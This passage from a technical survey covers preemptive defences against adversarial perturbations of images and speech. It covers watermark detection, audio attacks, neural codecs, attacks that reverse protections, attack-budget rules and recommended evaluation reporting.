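The mark acts as a key and has the same weakness if the attacker sees marked images. Suppose the embedder adds a fixed pattern of four levels to photographs whose values have a standard deviation of 64 levels. Averaging 1,000 marked photographs shrinks the variation between pictures to about two levels (64/√1,000). After subtracting the average of ordinary photographs, the attacker can see most of the pattern. Keeping the mark inside the receiver's system avoids this, but then the defence isn't preemptive.

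In *A Watermarking-Based Framework for Protecting Deep Image Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks*, Sun and Yang (2021) do act before the attack. As Sun's thesis describes the framework, an encoder marks the image, an adversary may then alter it, and a detector checks it. The idea comes from semi-fragile watermarks, which survive harmless processing but break when someone tampers with the image. The receiver needs the detector as well as the classifier.

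The detector caught almost all attacks by PGD and its one-step predecessor FGSM, including versions adapted to the defence, and the method guarantees no false alarms. Marking the images lowered accuracy by an average of 0.63 percentage points across three ImageNet-style classifiers. These are good results, but Sun and Yang cite a study that defeated all ten of the detection methods it examined. Detection also gives the sender less than preemptive robustification does. The receiver can only reject an altered image, so an attacker can keep a photograph from being labelled just by breaking the mark. A digital signature would also detect the change, without depending on how a neural network behaves.

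*Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) suggests that marks are easier to forge than they seemed. It reports that an attacker with one marked image can put the same user's genuine mark on a fake image without decoding the mark. This works because the detector is so sensitive that it can also read the message from the residual, the faint change the mark makes to the image. A man in the middle who could extract that residual might alter an image and then mark it again. The attack targets marks that prove ownership, which have to be robust, and it may not work on Sun and Yang's more fragile marks. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) studies how a second watermark can remove the first, which matters less here because a missing mark would reveal the tampering.

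Newer marks carry information about the picture itself. *All in One* (2026) hides 152 numbers in a photograph of a face. 136 of them give the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and the other 16 identify the file. If someone swaps the face, the points in the picture no longer match those in the mark. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes other schemes that embed data from which the receiver can sometimes restore the original content. Both kinds of mark are embedded before the attack, but they are meant for visible edits. An adversarial perturbation of 8/255 leaves the eyes and mouth where they were, so comparing facial points would not detect it.

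## Speech and other audio

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, which a converter measures thousands of times a second. Speech recognisers commonly work with 16,000 measurements per second, so ten seconds of speech is 160,000 numbers, slightly more than in an ImageNet photograph. A phone or smart speaker usually compresses the recording and sends it to a server. The server decompresses it, cuts it into short overlapping slices and works out how loud each slice is at each frequency. A neural network turns the result into text.

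An attacker can add sound in the room or alter the audio data after it is recorded. As with cameras, preemptive robustification can help only against changes made after recording.

### Attacks through the air and attacks on recordings

A sound played in a room reaches the microphone directly and also as many weaker, delayed echoes. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, model this as a convolution:

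y(t) = Σ h(k) · x(t − k), summed over all delays k

Here x is the sound from the loudspeaker, y is the sound at the microphone, and h(k) is how strongly the sound arrives after a delay of k. The echoes smear a computed perturbation. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner could make a recogniser called DeepSpeech transcribe a recording as any sentence they chose, but *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that the attack failed when the altered recording played through a loudspeaker.

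A man-in-the-middle attacker changes the data directly, so room echoes don't affect the attack. However, the best-known papers on speech attacks don't demonstrate interception of a recording. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, altered sound files and passed some of them through simulated rooms. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, attacked DeepSpeech through the air, with phrases of two or three words. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) measures how well four defences protect systems that identify people by voice, but does not list interception among its contributions.

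Newer work has much the same gap. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes a short sound that an attacker plays near someone who is talking to a speech recogniser. The attacker computes the sound in advance and doesn't need to know what the person will say or when. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested its attacks offline, on public recordings and models.

Nobody seems to have published a demonstration of an attacker intercepting a phone call or a voice assistant's traffic and adding an adversarial perturbation. Encryption is an obstacle here, as it is for photographs. Stored recordings may be easier to reach. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, imagine an attacker who replaces part of a video's soundtrack so that the platform's automatic subtitles contain an insult. They assume the attacker has full access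 to the translation model and don't explain how the attacker would gain access to someone else's video.

### Time, loudness and words

A sender can analyse a whole photograph before changing it, but in a live call the sender has to change the audio before the speaker finishes the sentence. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2021) trains a network that uses recent speech to predict a disturbance for the speech about to come, meant to make a recogniser fail. A sender's program could instead delay the audio by a fraction of a second and protect each piece before releasing it. The attacker faces the same limit, and has to predict, add a delay or use a pattern computed in advance.

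Audio also needs a different kind of budget. A limit on the change to each number works fairly well for images, but people easily hear a faint hiss during a pause and miss a much stronger disturbance under a loud vowel. Qin and colleagues therefore use frequency masking, the effect by which a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. For every slice of the recording, their program estimates a masking threshold θ(k), the loudness below which a listener won't notice an added sound at frequency k. If p(k) is the loudness of the perturbation, the penalty for being audible is

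average over all frequencies k of max( p(k) − θ(k), 0 )

Suppose the threshold at some frequency is 40 decibels. A perturbation of 35 decibels then adds no penalty, and one of 46 decibels adds a penalty of 6. The attack first finds a small perturbation that works under an ordinary ℓ∞ limit, then drops the limit and reduces this penalty instead.

The attack produced the chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings tested. Listeners heard noise in 23% of the altered recordings, compared with 19% of the originals and 66% of recordings altered by Carlini and Wagner's method. In a direct comparison, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise was much easier to hear in the versions made to work in simulated rooms. Even after masking, listeners noticed it in 83% of them, and the attack succeeded only about half the time.

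A sender could also use masking to hide a defensive perturbation, but compression may remove it, because codecs such as MP3 and AAC discard details that masking makes hard to hear. Phones and calling apps nearly always compress speech, whereas a photograph may be sent in a lossless format.

The output is different as well. A recogniser produces a sequence of words, and researchers usually score it by word error rate:

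WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Extra words can push the rate above 100%. If "do not send the money" becomes "do send the money", the rate is only 20%, although the meaning is reversed. A test of protected speech would therefore need to count fully correct sentences as well as word errors.

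This makes the sender's first guess less reliable. Lingvo, the recogniser that Qin and colleagues attacked, had a word error rate of 4.47% on unaltered recordings but transcribed only 58.6% of sentences without error. If a sender protected Lingvo's transcripts, about four in ten would contain at least one mistake that the protection would help to preserve.

### Cleaning the audio at the receiving end

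Most defences for speech work at the receiver. *ADAGIO* (2018), an early demonstration program, lets a user attack a recording so that its last word is transcribed as "marissa" instead of "joanna", then compress the recording as an MP3 to recover the correct transcript.

Neural codecs, which compress sound with a trained network, do this better. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested three of them. Such a codec turns each moment of sound into a list of numbers and replaces it with the nearest entry in a fixed table, called a codebook. It then looks up the remaining error in another codebook, and so on:

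q_k = nearest entry to r_k, and r_(k+1) = r_k − q_k

To encode the number 7.3, for example, a codec might first pick 5, the closest value in a codebook containing 0, 5 and 10. This leaves 2.3, for which it picks 2 from a second codebook containing −2, 0 and 2. The codec sends both choices, and the receiver adds them to get 7. Using more codebooks preserves more of the speech but also more of the attack.

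The tests used 1,000 recordings of people reading aloud and two recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The waveform ranged from −1 to 1. The attacker used PGD and could change each value by up to 0.001, but did not know about the codec. Random noise of that size had almost no effect.

| Processing before recognition | Word error rate, Whisper | Word error rate, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no codec | 5.25% | 3.94% |
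| Attack, no codec | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| Attack, then MP3 | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Attack, then Opus | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| Attack, then EnCodec (neural) | 10.53% | 5.67% |
| Attack, then DAC (neural) | 11.07% | 6.28% |
| Attack, then Mimi (neural) | 8.94% | 5.17% |

MP3 and Opus worsened wav2vec 2.0's performance, probably because such heavy compression damaged the speech more than the attack had. The neural codecs helped both recognisers at similar or lower data rates.

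An attacker who knows about the codec needs a gradient through it, but the step that chooses the nearest codebook entry provides none. Prescott and colleagues first tried a shortcut that Athalye and colleagues had used against JPEG, treating the codec as if it left the sound unchanged. With an attack budget of 0.005, Whisper's word error rate was only about 7% with each neural codec in place, compared with 77% under PGD with no codec. But the attack had barely raised the recogniser's loss, which suggested that the attack was weak.

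Their stronger attack replaces the choice of one entry with a weighted average of all of them. Entry e_j gets a weight proportional to

exp( −‖r − e_j‖² / τ )

The attack gradually lowers τ, so that the nearest entry gets almost all the weight and the average approaches the entry the codec actually chooses. It caused many more errors with small and medium numbers of codebooks, and largely removed the advantage a medium number had against the unaware attacker. Prescott and colleagues didn't tune the attack for each codec, so a determined attacker might do better.

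### Speech altered in advance to make a model fail

There seems to be no published method that alters speech in advance to keep a recogniser's transcript correct. Wang and colleagues mention audio among the media that attackers can perturb, but MSPD is a method for images. Existing methods that perturb speech in advance are meant to make a model fail.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, protect recordings against voice cloning. (This is a different group from the one that developed CROWN-IBP.) A fraudster may collect someone's recordings and train a speech generator on them. SafeSpeech adds a perturbation before upload that leaves the generator with little to learn. It computes the perturbation on a surrogate generator by minimising

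‖x′ − x̂‖₁ + β · [ D(x̂, z) + ‖x̂ − z‖₁ ] + α · P

Here x′ is the protected recording, x̂ is the generator's output and z is random noise, all converted to loudness at each frequency. D measures the difference between two distributions, and P is a penalty for audible changes. The first term makes the recording look as if the generator had already learned it, so training on it changes the generator little. The β term pulls the output towards noise.

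The generator BERT-VITS2 produced speech with a word error rate of 24% when trained on one speaker's unprotected recordings and 99.6% when trained on protected ones. Similarity to the real voice fell from 0.604 to 0.204, below the 0.25 threshold Zhang and colleagues use for a successful clone. The perturbation also worked on generators other than the surrogate, but its effect varied. When StyleTTS2 was trained on protected recordings from a dataset with several speakers, its word error rate was only 17%, and its similarity score stayed slightly above the threshold.

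The changes are audible. Listeners rated the protected recordings 3.19 out of 5 for naturalness, although over 98% of them recognised the voice as the same person's. Such changes may be acceptable for preventing voice cloning, but probably not for making a transcript slightly more reliable.

Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, protect people who have released anonymised recordings. An anonymiser keeps the words but replaces the voice. An attacker who suspects a particular person can run an ordinary recording of them, perhaps from social media, through the same anonymiser and compare the results. Panariello and colleagues alter the ordinary recording before upload so that the anonymiser garbles it. They try to change as many of the anonymiser's codebook choices as possible, stopping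 after 700 steps or once 95% of the choices have changed.

The measure of privacy is the equal error rate, which is the error rate of a voice-matching system when it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. At 50%, the attacker is only guessing. With the anonymiser B4, the rate rose from 14% to 45%.

The perturbation targeted only the anonymiser, but it also increased speech recognition errors. With no limit on the perturbation's size, one recogniser's word error rate on the altered recordings rose from 1.85% to 29.58%, while a different recogniser's was 6.6%. With the size limited to 0.3, the first recogniser's rate was 7.01% and privacy was almost as good. Panariello and colleagues couldn't explain the effect, since the anonymiser and the recogniser share no components. This matters for protecting transcripts, because a change that helps one recogniser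 might harm another.

### Removing the changes again

The perturbations in SafeSpeech withstood ordinary processing fairly well. The cloned speech still had a word error rate of 93.5% after MP3 compression and 85.7% after cleaning with a diffusion model. The neural denoiser DEMUCS weakened the protection more, lowering the rate to 57.3% and raising the similarity score to 0.284. That score is above Zhang and colleagues' own threshold for a successful clone, though they still call the resulting voice dissimilar. A diffusion model trained on perturbed speech removed nearly all the benefit of the protection for anonymised voices when the perturbation was limited to 0.3 or less.

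In *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested perturbations meant to stop a system from recognising a speaker, and varied how much the person removing them knew. They produced some perturbations with an iterative gradient method (MI-FGSM) and others with a neural network that needs only one pass (SSED). The table gives equal error rates for male speakers. A rate close to the original 1.21% means that the system can identify the speaker again.

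| Treatment | Iterative method | One-pass network |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 1.21% | 1.21% |
| Perturbed, no treatment | 56.74% | 18.62% |
| AAC compression | 21.58% | 12.60% |
| Added random noise | 13.03% | 4.92% |
| Denoiser trained on perturbed examples | 30.67% | 1.31% |
| Remover trained together with the network | not possible | 1.21% |

A denoiser trained on examples from the one-pass network removed almost all of that network's effect. The iterative perturbations were harder to learn, presumably because the method computes each one separately. If this carries over to preemptive robustification, a robustifier like the one in A5 would be easier to reverse than a separate search on each recording. The remover in the last row is less of a threat, since an attacker would have to take part in the sender's training or steal the result.

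Adding noise counteracted the iterative perturbations better than the trained denoiser did, even though the noise moved the recording further from the original waveform and the denoiser brought it closer. Restoring the system's answer therefore did not require restoring the waveform, and an attacker may need only a little noise to cancel a protection.

These survival results probably overstate how well a transcript can be protected. When the sender wants a model to fail, damage from compression or cleaning helps the sender. Panariello and colleagues found that most cleaning methods weakened their perturbation but distorted the speech enough to hinder the attacker anyway. When the sender wants a correct transcript, the same processing weakens the protection and also makes the words harder to recognise.

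### What a direct test would need

A test of preemptive robustification for speech would need a recogniser that already has some resistance to attacks, since MSPD did almost nothing for ordinary image classifiers. Wav2vec 2.0 might be a starting point, because its word error rate was 34% with an attack budget of 0.02 and no codec, compared with 96% for Whisper, though part of the difference may come from how well PGD works on each. An adversarially trained recogniser would be a safer choice.

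The sender would protect each recording twice, once using a transcript from a separate, accurate recogniser and once using the true transcript, to show how much errors in the recogniser's transcript matter. The recording would pass through a common codec before the attacker altered it, as usually happens in a call. The sender and attacker should have equal budgets, preferably based on masking. Some attacks should try to cause any transcription error, and others should try to insert a chosen sentence. The protected recordings should be tested on several recognisers.

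Voice messages would be easier to protect than live calls, because the sender has the whole recording and can take several seconds to process it. For calls, the sender would need either a robustifier that adds only a short delay or a pattern prepared in advance. SafeSpeech can compute a perturbation for one speaker in about 10.6 seconds and then keep applying it. A fixed pattern that keeps every future sentence correctly recognized is probably much harder to find, since it would have to protect words the speaker hasn't yet chosen.

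## Attackers who know of the defence, and how robustness is scored

In most tests of preemptive robustification, the attacker doesn't know that the image has been protected. A real attacker might know, since the methods are public and a popular app for protecting photographs would soon attract attention. Two of the groups that developed preemptive defences also designed attacks that first try to undo the protection. How harmful these attacks seem depends heavily on whether the tester measures the attack budget from the protected image or the original.

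### Running the search backwards

Moon and colleagues give their aware attacker full access to the classifier and the exact settings of the bi-level search. The attacker sees only the protected image x_r and tries to work out what the original looked like. The attacker follows the search's own procedure but raises the loss after each simulated attack instead of lowering it:

1. Start with an estimate equal to x_r.
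2. Attack the estimate with 20 steps of PGD.
3. Move the estimate a short way in the direction that raises the loss of the attacked image, staying within ε_D of x_r.
4. Return to step 2, until the estimate has had 100 updates.
5. Attack the finished estimate with PGD or AutoAttack.

The estimate is usually a little off, so the attacker may need a smaller budget in step 5 to end up close to the true original. Moon and colleagues tried a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the attack budget, and reported the lowest accuracy of the four.

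The reconstruction was close to the original when the sender's search had started from the original, but much less accurate when the search had started at a random point within ε_D of it. With random starts on CIFAR-10 and ℓ2 budgets of 0.5, about 80% of the reconstructed images were roughly 0.5 away from the originals.

Geometry probably explains that distance. Reversing the sender's path leads, at best, back to its starting point, which is now random. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. The inner part, out to 99% of the radius, holds only 0.99³⁰⁷² of the volume, less than one part in ten trillion. If the sender picks the starting point uniformly from the ball, it is almost exactly 0.5 from the original, and even a perfect reversal would be wrong by that much.

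A random start therefore hides the original's exact pixel values with little extra computation, but it doesn't make the protected image itself any harder to attack.

### Applying the protection a second time

Wang and colleagues use a simpler attack, which they call Preemptive Reversion. They noticed that protecting an image twice changes it in nearly the same way both times. An attacker can therefore protect x_r again, which gives x_rr, and subtract the new change:

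estimate = x_r − (x_rr − x_r) = 2x_r − x_rr

For the linear classifier with three inputs, this recovers the original exactly. Protection moved (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0, 0.3). If negative values are allowed, a second round of protection gives (0.7, −0.2, 0.5), and the formula returns (0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

On a neural network, the second change d₂ differs somewhat from the first change d₁, partly because MSPD averages gradients over random noise. The estimate of the original x is therefore x + d₁ − d₂. Wang and colleagues show that the error is small if the method makes similar changes to similar images.

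They also needed to show that the attack removes the protection and doesn't just damage the image. Protecting images with accurate labels raises the target's clean accuracy, and either removal or damage would lower it again. So in the early version of their paper, they also protected images using labels from a less accurate classifier, which reduced the target's clean accuracy. Damage would reduce it further, while removing the protection should raise it again. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 93.5% for the original images. "Fast Preemption" is the early version of MSPD.

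| Protection and labels | Protected | After JPEG | After diffusion purification | Reversion, same surrogate | Reversion, different surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-level search, less accurate labels | 91.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 93.1% | 90.7% |
| Fast Preemption, less accurate labels | 91.3% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 93.4% | 90.6% |
| Fast Preemption, accurate labels | 95.5% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.6% |

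Only reversion with the sender's own surrogate brought accuracy back up in the first two rows. JPEG compression and purification, which need no knowledge of the defence, just damaged the images.

The 2026 version measures robust accuracy when an attack follows the reversion. On the top CIFAR-10 classifier, robust accuracy was 74.0% for unprotected images. Reversion lowered MSPD's accuracy from 86.3% to 76.2%, removing about four fifths of its gain over that baseline. For the bi-level search, apparently in its two-update form, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 73.6%, slightly below the baseline.

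### Keeping the surrogate secret

Wang and colleagues argue that this attack is unrealistic because the attacker needs the sender's exact surrogate, preprocessing and settings. In their tests, reversion failed when the attacker's surrogate had different weights or a different architecture. A cautious sender could train a private surrogate, which would work like a secret key. A small network is enough for this, though Wang and colleagues concede that adversarial training is still a burden for an ordinary user.

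Most senders would probably keep the default settings. MSPD's surrogates are public, and an attacker could try each publicly available robust classifier in turn. Wang and colleagues reply that the attacker would have to query the target system many times to find out which guess was right. But the attacker may be able to find out offline. MSPD lowers the loss on its own surrogate, so a batch of protected photographs should have an unusually low loss on the right classifier. Nobody seems to have tested this.

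A private surrogate is also hard to distribute. If an app contains the surrogate, the attacker can install the app and extract it. The app could instead send each photograph to a server for protection, but then the unprotected original would leave the phone. In either case, the attacker could protect thousands of their own photographs and train a network to reverse the change. Tests on speech perturbations by Chen, Guo and colleagues suggest that this would be harder with MSPD than with a one-pass robustifier, because MSPD computes the change separately for each photograph.

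The private key is also weaker than a cryptographic one because a wrong key still partly works. The proof that reversion fails when the surrogate is unknown assumes that a network with a different architecture would produce a change almost at right angles to the sender's. That may be true of ordinary networks, but an attacker would choose a robust one. Wang and colleagues themselves measured a gradient similarity of 0.49 between two adversarially trained networks with different architectures.

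Suppose the two changes both have length D and a cosine similarity of α. Subtracting the attacker's change leaves an error of

D · √(2 − 2α)

For α = 0.49, the error is 1.01D, so the attacker ends up no closer to the original than before. Subtracting only 49% of the change reduces the error to D · √(1 − α²), or 0.87D. Wang and colleagues are therefore right that an attacker using the wrong surrogate won't recover the original pixels, at least if the changes are about as similar as the gradients.

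An attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong answer, and recovering the original pixels is only a means to that. An attacker with a different robust network can exploit the weaknesses that networks share, which also let the protection work on an unseen target. A surrogate whose gradients resembled no other network's would be an excellent secret key, but the protection wouldn't transfer to the target classifier.

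### Undoing a sharpening filter

FPR has no surrogate to keep secret. Its sharpening filter is linear apart from clipping and the rounding of values when the program saves the image, so an attacker can divide its effect out again. An image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, and away from its borders the filter multiplies each pattern by

1 + s · [ 9 − (1 + 2 cos u)(1 + 2 cos v) ]

where s is the sharpening strength, and u and v are the pattern's horizontal and vertical frequencies. The part in square brackets is 0 for a flat area and at most 12, for stripes one pixel wide. At a strength of 0.25, the filter therefore multiplies every pattern by a number between 1 and 4.

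For example, stripes that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 differ from their average by 0.1. A strength s of 0.25 multiplies this difference by 4, so the stripes become 0.1 and 0.9. An attacker who knows s can divide the difference by 4 to get the original stripes back. Rounding does little to prevent this, because the inverse filter never divides by less than 1 and so can't magnify the rounding errors overall. Clipping does lose information, because stripes of 0.3 and 0.7, for instance, would become −0.3 and 1.3, which the program cuts off at 0 and 1.

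An attacker who doesn't know s could try removing the sharpening with a few different values and keep the most natural-looking result. Liang and Pun did not test attackers who remove the sharpening. Their transfer attacks started from the sharpened image or a JPEG-compressed copy of it. If the attacker removed the sharpening first, the attacks would probably succeed about as often as they do on unprotected images, except where clipping had destroyed detail.

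The sender could choose the strength at random for each region of the image, or use a filter that is harder to invert. Either change would complicate the attack, but would need testing against an attacker who knew about it.

### Two ways to measure the attack budget

With preemptive protection, a tester can measure the attack budget from either the original image or the protected one, instead of only the original. The choice affects which attacks the tester counts.

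Suppose the original value is 120 and the sender raises it to 128, using the full defence budget of 8/255. The table shows the values an attacker could move it to.

| Final value | Distance from protected value (128) | Distance from original value (120) | Within budget of protected image? | Within budget of original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 16 | 8 | no | yes |
| 120 | 8 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 128 | 0 | 8 | yes | yes |
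| 136 | 8 | 16 | yes | no |

If the tester measures the attacker's change from the protected image, the final pixel value can differ from the original by up to 16/255. If the tester measures it from the original, the final value can differ by as much from the protected image. Each rule permits some attacks that the other forbids.

For the linear classifier with three inputs, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can't change the answer from "dog" if the budget is measured from the protected version. If it is measured from the original, the attacker can reach (0.1, 0.4, −0.1), and the answer becomes "cat".

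If the attacker's changes are measured from the original image, the sender cannot protect a vulnerable image against an attacker who recovers the original exactly, because that attacker can carry out the attack that would have worked without protection. To stop this attack, the sender would need a protected image that is safe against every change of up to 16/255. That range includes every image within 8/255 of the original, so if such a protected image existed, the original would already have been safe.

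Under this rule, protection can therefore work only by keeping the attacker unsure of the original image's values. The robustness of the protected image doesn't matter. A sender could get a very good score by moving every value up or down by eight levels at random. This would not make the image more robust, but the attacker would have to guess the right direction for every value they altered, because any move in the wrong direction would exceed the budget.

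### Why the aware attacker looks weaker

Moon and colleagues count an attack by the aware attacker only if the result lies within ε_A of the discarded original. For the unaware attacker, they measure this distance from the protected image. The table compares the two attackers under AutoAttack, with equal budgets for the sender and attacker.

| Data and budget | Training | No protection | Unaware attacker, counted from protected image | Aware attacker, counted from original |
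|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Adversarial | 51.68% | 81.70% | 86.72% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Preemptively robust | not given | 82.88% | 88.54% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Adversarial | 71.21% | 83.56% | 79.48% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Preemptively robust | not given | 89.32% | 80.79% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Adversarial | 27.52% | 47.14% | 56.24% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Preemptively robust | not given | 48.24% | 61.01% |
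| ImageNet, ℓ2 3.0 | Adversarial | 27.58% | 43.32% | 37.49% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 3.0 | Preemptively robust | not given | 43.60% | 47.54% |

On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget, the preemptively robust classifier scored 88.54% against an attacker who knew of the defence and 82.88% against one who didn't. The higher score against the aware attacker can't reflect a real advantage for the sender, because that attacker can always ignore what they know and run the ordinary attack.

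The four ℓ∞ figures for the aware attacker also match the accuracy on unattacked protected images to the last digit. Each test used 10,000 images, so one more error would have changed that digit. Apparently, none of the aware attacker's attacks counted as a success.

Moon and colleagues explain that one badly reconstructed pixel is enough to break an ℓ∞ budget. Suppose the attacker has a 99.9% chance of keeping each value within the budget, independently of the others. The chance of keeping all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image within it is 0.999³⁰⁷², or about 5%. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the chance is practically zero. An attack could therefore fool the classifier with an image that looks normal and still count as a failure because of one pixel.

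An ℓ2 budget leaves more room for an attack because it limits the combined size of all the errors. If the reconstruction is 0.4 from the original and the attack adds 0.3 at right angles to that error, the total distance is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, which is just within the budget. Under an ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, the aware attacker did better, lowering the accuracy of the preemptively robust classifier to 80.79%, compared with 89.32% for the unaware attacker. Protection still helped, since the adversarially trained classifier scored 71.21% on unprotected images.

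The special training raised accuracy by nearly six points against the unaware attacker but by only 1.3 points against the aware one.

On ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget, the aware attacker did more damage than the unaware one to the adversarially trained classifier but less to the preemptively robust one. For the smoothed classifiers, switching from the unaware to the aware attacker lowered accuracy from 89.98% to 80.71% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 57.24% to 67.72% on ImageNet. Wherever the aware attacker appears to do less damage, the lower accuracy, measured against the unaware attacker, is the one to quote.

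The certified results do not have this problem, but both A5 and the smoothing method certify a region around the protected image. An attacker who undoes the protection before attacking may produce an image outside that region, where the certificate does not apply.

### What a real attacker would be limited by

An attack budget limits how much an attacker can change an image, because in practice the change should go unnoticed. It is more natural to measure that change from the protected image than from the original. Once the sender has deleted the original photograph, a man in the middle has no reason to stay close to it, and nobody else can check whether he did. The only other copy is likely to be the protected photograph on the sender's phone.

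That rule is also too narrow. If an attacker removes the protection and then changes the original by 8/255, the result still looks like an ordinary photograph, even though it may be 16/255 from the protected version. With FPR, removing the sharpening could change some values by 50 levels or more, and the picture would only look unsharpened.

The fairest simple rule is probably to let the attacker use either budget, and to count an image as robust only if both kinds of attack fail. The figures from Moon and colleagues allow a rough estimate for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget. The preemptively robust classifier was right on 92.57% of protected images. The unaware attacker made it wrong on another 3.25% of all images, and the aware attacker on another 11.78%. Accuracy under the combined rule would therefore be between 77.54%, if the two sets of images did not overlap, and 80.79%, if they overlapped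 as much as possible. Even the lower figure is more than six points above the 71.21% for unprotected images on the adversarially trained classifier.

For MSPD, the reversion result of 76.2% is more relevant if the attacker knows the surrogate. The attacker first moves the image by up to 8/255 to remove the protection and then, presumably, by up to another 8/255 to attack it, so the final image can be as far as 16/255 from the protected one.

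An attacker who can change the protected image by up to 16/255 doesn't need to reverse the protection. With that budget, ordinary PGD reduced accuracy on MSPD's images to 60.3%, much lower than the 76.2% after reversion, even though PGD is usually a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Keeping the surrogate secret would not have helped, because PGD uses only the target's gradients.

Reversion still has one advantage for the attacker, because the result stays closer to a natural photograph. A direct attack of 16/255 on a protected image can leave it 24/255 from the original, which people are more likely to notice. Which attack is more dangerous depends on how closely people inspect the images.

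### Comparing one defence with another

Published comparisons between preemptive defences also depend on the budgets and classifiers used. In the test by Wang and colleagues, A5 scored 73.7%, against 74.0% for no protection. Taken alone, this result suggests that A5 provides no benefit.

Wang and colleagues tested A5 under very different conditions from those it was designed for. Their defence budget was a quarter of the one used for A5's best CIFAR-10 result, which also relied on joint training with the classifier. Frosio and Kautz aimed to lower the certified error, while Wang and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack on a much larger classifier that would be hard to certify.

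Giving both methods the same defence budget was reasonable, and so was testing A5 on an unfamiliar classifier to represent a sender who doesn't know the target. But the result is weak evidence of how well A5 protects the classifier it was trained for. The 0.3-point difference from no protection is three images in every thousand, too few to be good evidence that A5 did harm.

A better comparison would test MSPD and A5/R on both kinds of classifier. On the large adversarially trained network, the tester would run AutoAttack against both methods, as was done here. On the classifier with certified training, the tester would protect the same images with each method and compute the certified error for both. The certificate depends only on the finished image and the classifier, so the tester can compute this error for images protected by any method.

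A tester should also check that an older method reproduces its published results before trying it somewhere new. In their study of diffusion purifiers for AI agents, Lin and colleagues first ran their versions of the purifiers on the original data and classifiers. One scored 69.5% against a published 74.5%, and another scored 72.3% against a published 70.3%. With 256 test images, both differences were within the margin of error. For A5, this would mean reproducing the certified error of 61.16% with equal budgets before moving to another target.

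A fair comparison also matches defences on their side effects, so Lin and colleagues limited simple filters to the diffusion purifier's loss of clean accuracy. Without that limit, the strongest JPEG setting kept 68.3% accuracy under attack, up from at most 40.0% with it, but lowered accuracy on clean shopping pages by 7.5 points, compared with 3.0 for the purifier. Preemptive defences such as FPR and MSPD would need to be matched on how much they visibly change the picture.

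### What a test should report

The attack needs as much scrutiny as the defence. Thermometer codes looked robust until Athalye and colleagues attacked them properly. More recently, Lin and colleagues tested a JPEG filter at quality 20 on questions about text in photographs. Accuracy was 70.6% when the attacker had prepared for qualities from 60 to 95, but it fell to 58.5% with the same filter once they added an attack prepared for qualities from 10 to 95.

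A convincing test of a preemptive defence would report the following:

- **Accuracy against several attackers.** One should know nothing about the defence, one should know the method but not the surrogate, and one should know everything. Each should also run the attacks available to those who know less, and an image should count as robust only if every attack fails.
- **Both distances.** The results should state how far the attacked images are from the protected images and from the originals, and give robust accuracy with the budget counted from each.
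- **A range of attack budgets.** Wang and colleagues tested 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 with a fixed defence budget of 8/255. This is more informative than a single budget, especially for schemes like rounding that work perfectly up to a limit and then fail.
- **Simple alternatives.** These should include no protection, random noise of the same size as the protection, and ordinary sharpening. Random noise is particularly important when the budget counts from the original, because it might score well without strengthening the image.
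- **Clean accuracy before and after protection, and where the labels came from.** Otherwise, a better first guess can look like greater robustness.
- **The same conditions for every method.** The methods should have the same test images and targets, the same labels and surrogates where they use them, and equally visible changes. If a method can't work under those conditions, the tester should add results for the conditions it was designed for.
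- **Evidence that the attack is strong enough.** Lin and colleagues ran their adaptive attack for 60 steps and then continued to 180 to see whether it had stopped improving. They also checked that accuracy didn't rise when the attacker had a larger budget, which would have meant that the attack was failing for technical reasons.
- **Whether people still recognise the images.** Two people in the same study sorted 200 attacked and 100 clean product photographs into categories, and they did at least as well on the attacked ones. Without such a check, a tester could blame the classifier for images that the attack had made unrecognisable.
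- **Margins of error, and results on images not used to choose the settings.** With 1,000 test images and an accuracy of about 80%, the margin is roughly 2.5 points either way. With 10,000 images it is about 0.8 points.

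## Signing and encrypting the data instead

Preemptive robustification works only if the sender can process the data before an attacker reaches it. A sender who can do that can usually sign the data too, and a signature lets the receiver detect any later change, even a change of one colour level in a single pixel. Wang and colleagues come close to raising this objection when they cite C2PA tags, which are cryptographic signatures, as evidence that people already process files before uploading them.

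### How a receiver detects a change

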